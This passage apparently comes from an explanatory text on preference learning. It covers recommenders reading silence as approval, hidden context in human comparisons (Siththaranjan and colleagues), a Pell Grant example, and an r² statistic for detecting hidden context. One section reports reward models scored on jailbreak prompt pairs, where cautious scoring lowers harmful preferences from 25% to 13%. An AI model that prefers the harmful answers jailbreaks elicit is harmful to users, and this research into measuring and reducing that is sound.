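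Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she looks. Suppose a session of calm music is worth 5 to her and a session with the singer is worth 4. If many other users want the singer, so that the recommender strongly favours the singer by default, she has to look more than

5 / (5 − 4) = 5

recommendations ahead before refusing pays off. If she is less patient than that, she accepts the singer every time and the recommender learns the wrong lesson.

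An extra button for signaling that she isn't interested can help, even though pressing it is a small nuisance. If pressing it lowers her utility by 0.1, she only has to look about 3.5 recommendations ahead. This suggests that a preference learner should give more weight to whether someone starts, or takes the trouble to object, than to how long she continues.

The learner may wrongly treat silence as approval. Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them and that the recommender has an accurate model of their behavior, but real users may never notice the button. A company could remind a random group of users that the button exists. If they start rejecting music they had been playing for hours, their earlier silence didn't mean they were satisfied.

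### When nobody recorded the condition

A learner can't add a term for autoplay if the log doesn't record which videos played automatically. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the learner's data. It includes random errors, differences in taste and differences in the instructions raters received.

They show that hidden context does little harm to the ranking of options if its effects are random and follow the same pattern for every option. Autoplay that always favours the quarrel doesn't meet this condition. In general, the standard method ranks options by their *Borda count*, a score from voting theory for how often, on average, people prefer an option to the others.

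This can be a problem even if nobody makes a mistake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 20 to each of two poorer students and −1 to each of eight richer students, because it wastes their time. On average it is worth (2 × 20 − 8 × 1) / 10 = 3.2 per student. But students vote against it by eight to two, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not by how much, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even an unlimited number of comparisons can't always recover the average value.

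One proposed method can at least detect hidden context. The learner estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and the range will be wide if people's reactions vary for reasons the data doesn't record. A statistic called r² then measures the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves. Researchers tested the method on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and others had judged which was less harmful. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings and 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings, but only 0.53 when the researchers combined them without labels. The drop showed that the combined data lacked information that affected the ratings.

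A learner can also use the range of scores to be more cautious. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25% of pairs. When another version of the new method scored each answer near the bottom of its range, the rate fell to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Without the cautious scoring, the new method preferred the harmful answer in 32% of pairs, more often than the standard model.

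A low r² doesn't show whether people made mistakes or simply wanted different things, so an analyst has to look at the answers with the widest ranges and find out why people disagreed. A high r² isn't proof of good data either. If every video in the log had played automatically, autoplay would have pushed every user the same way and created no extra disagreement for the method to detect. The company would have to turn autoplay off for some users to detect its effect.
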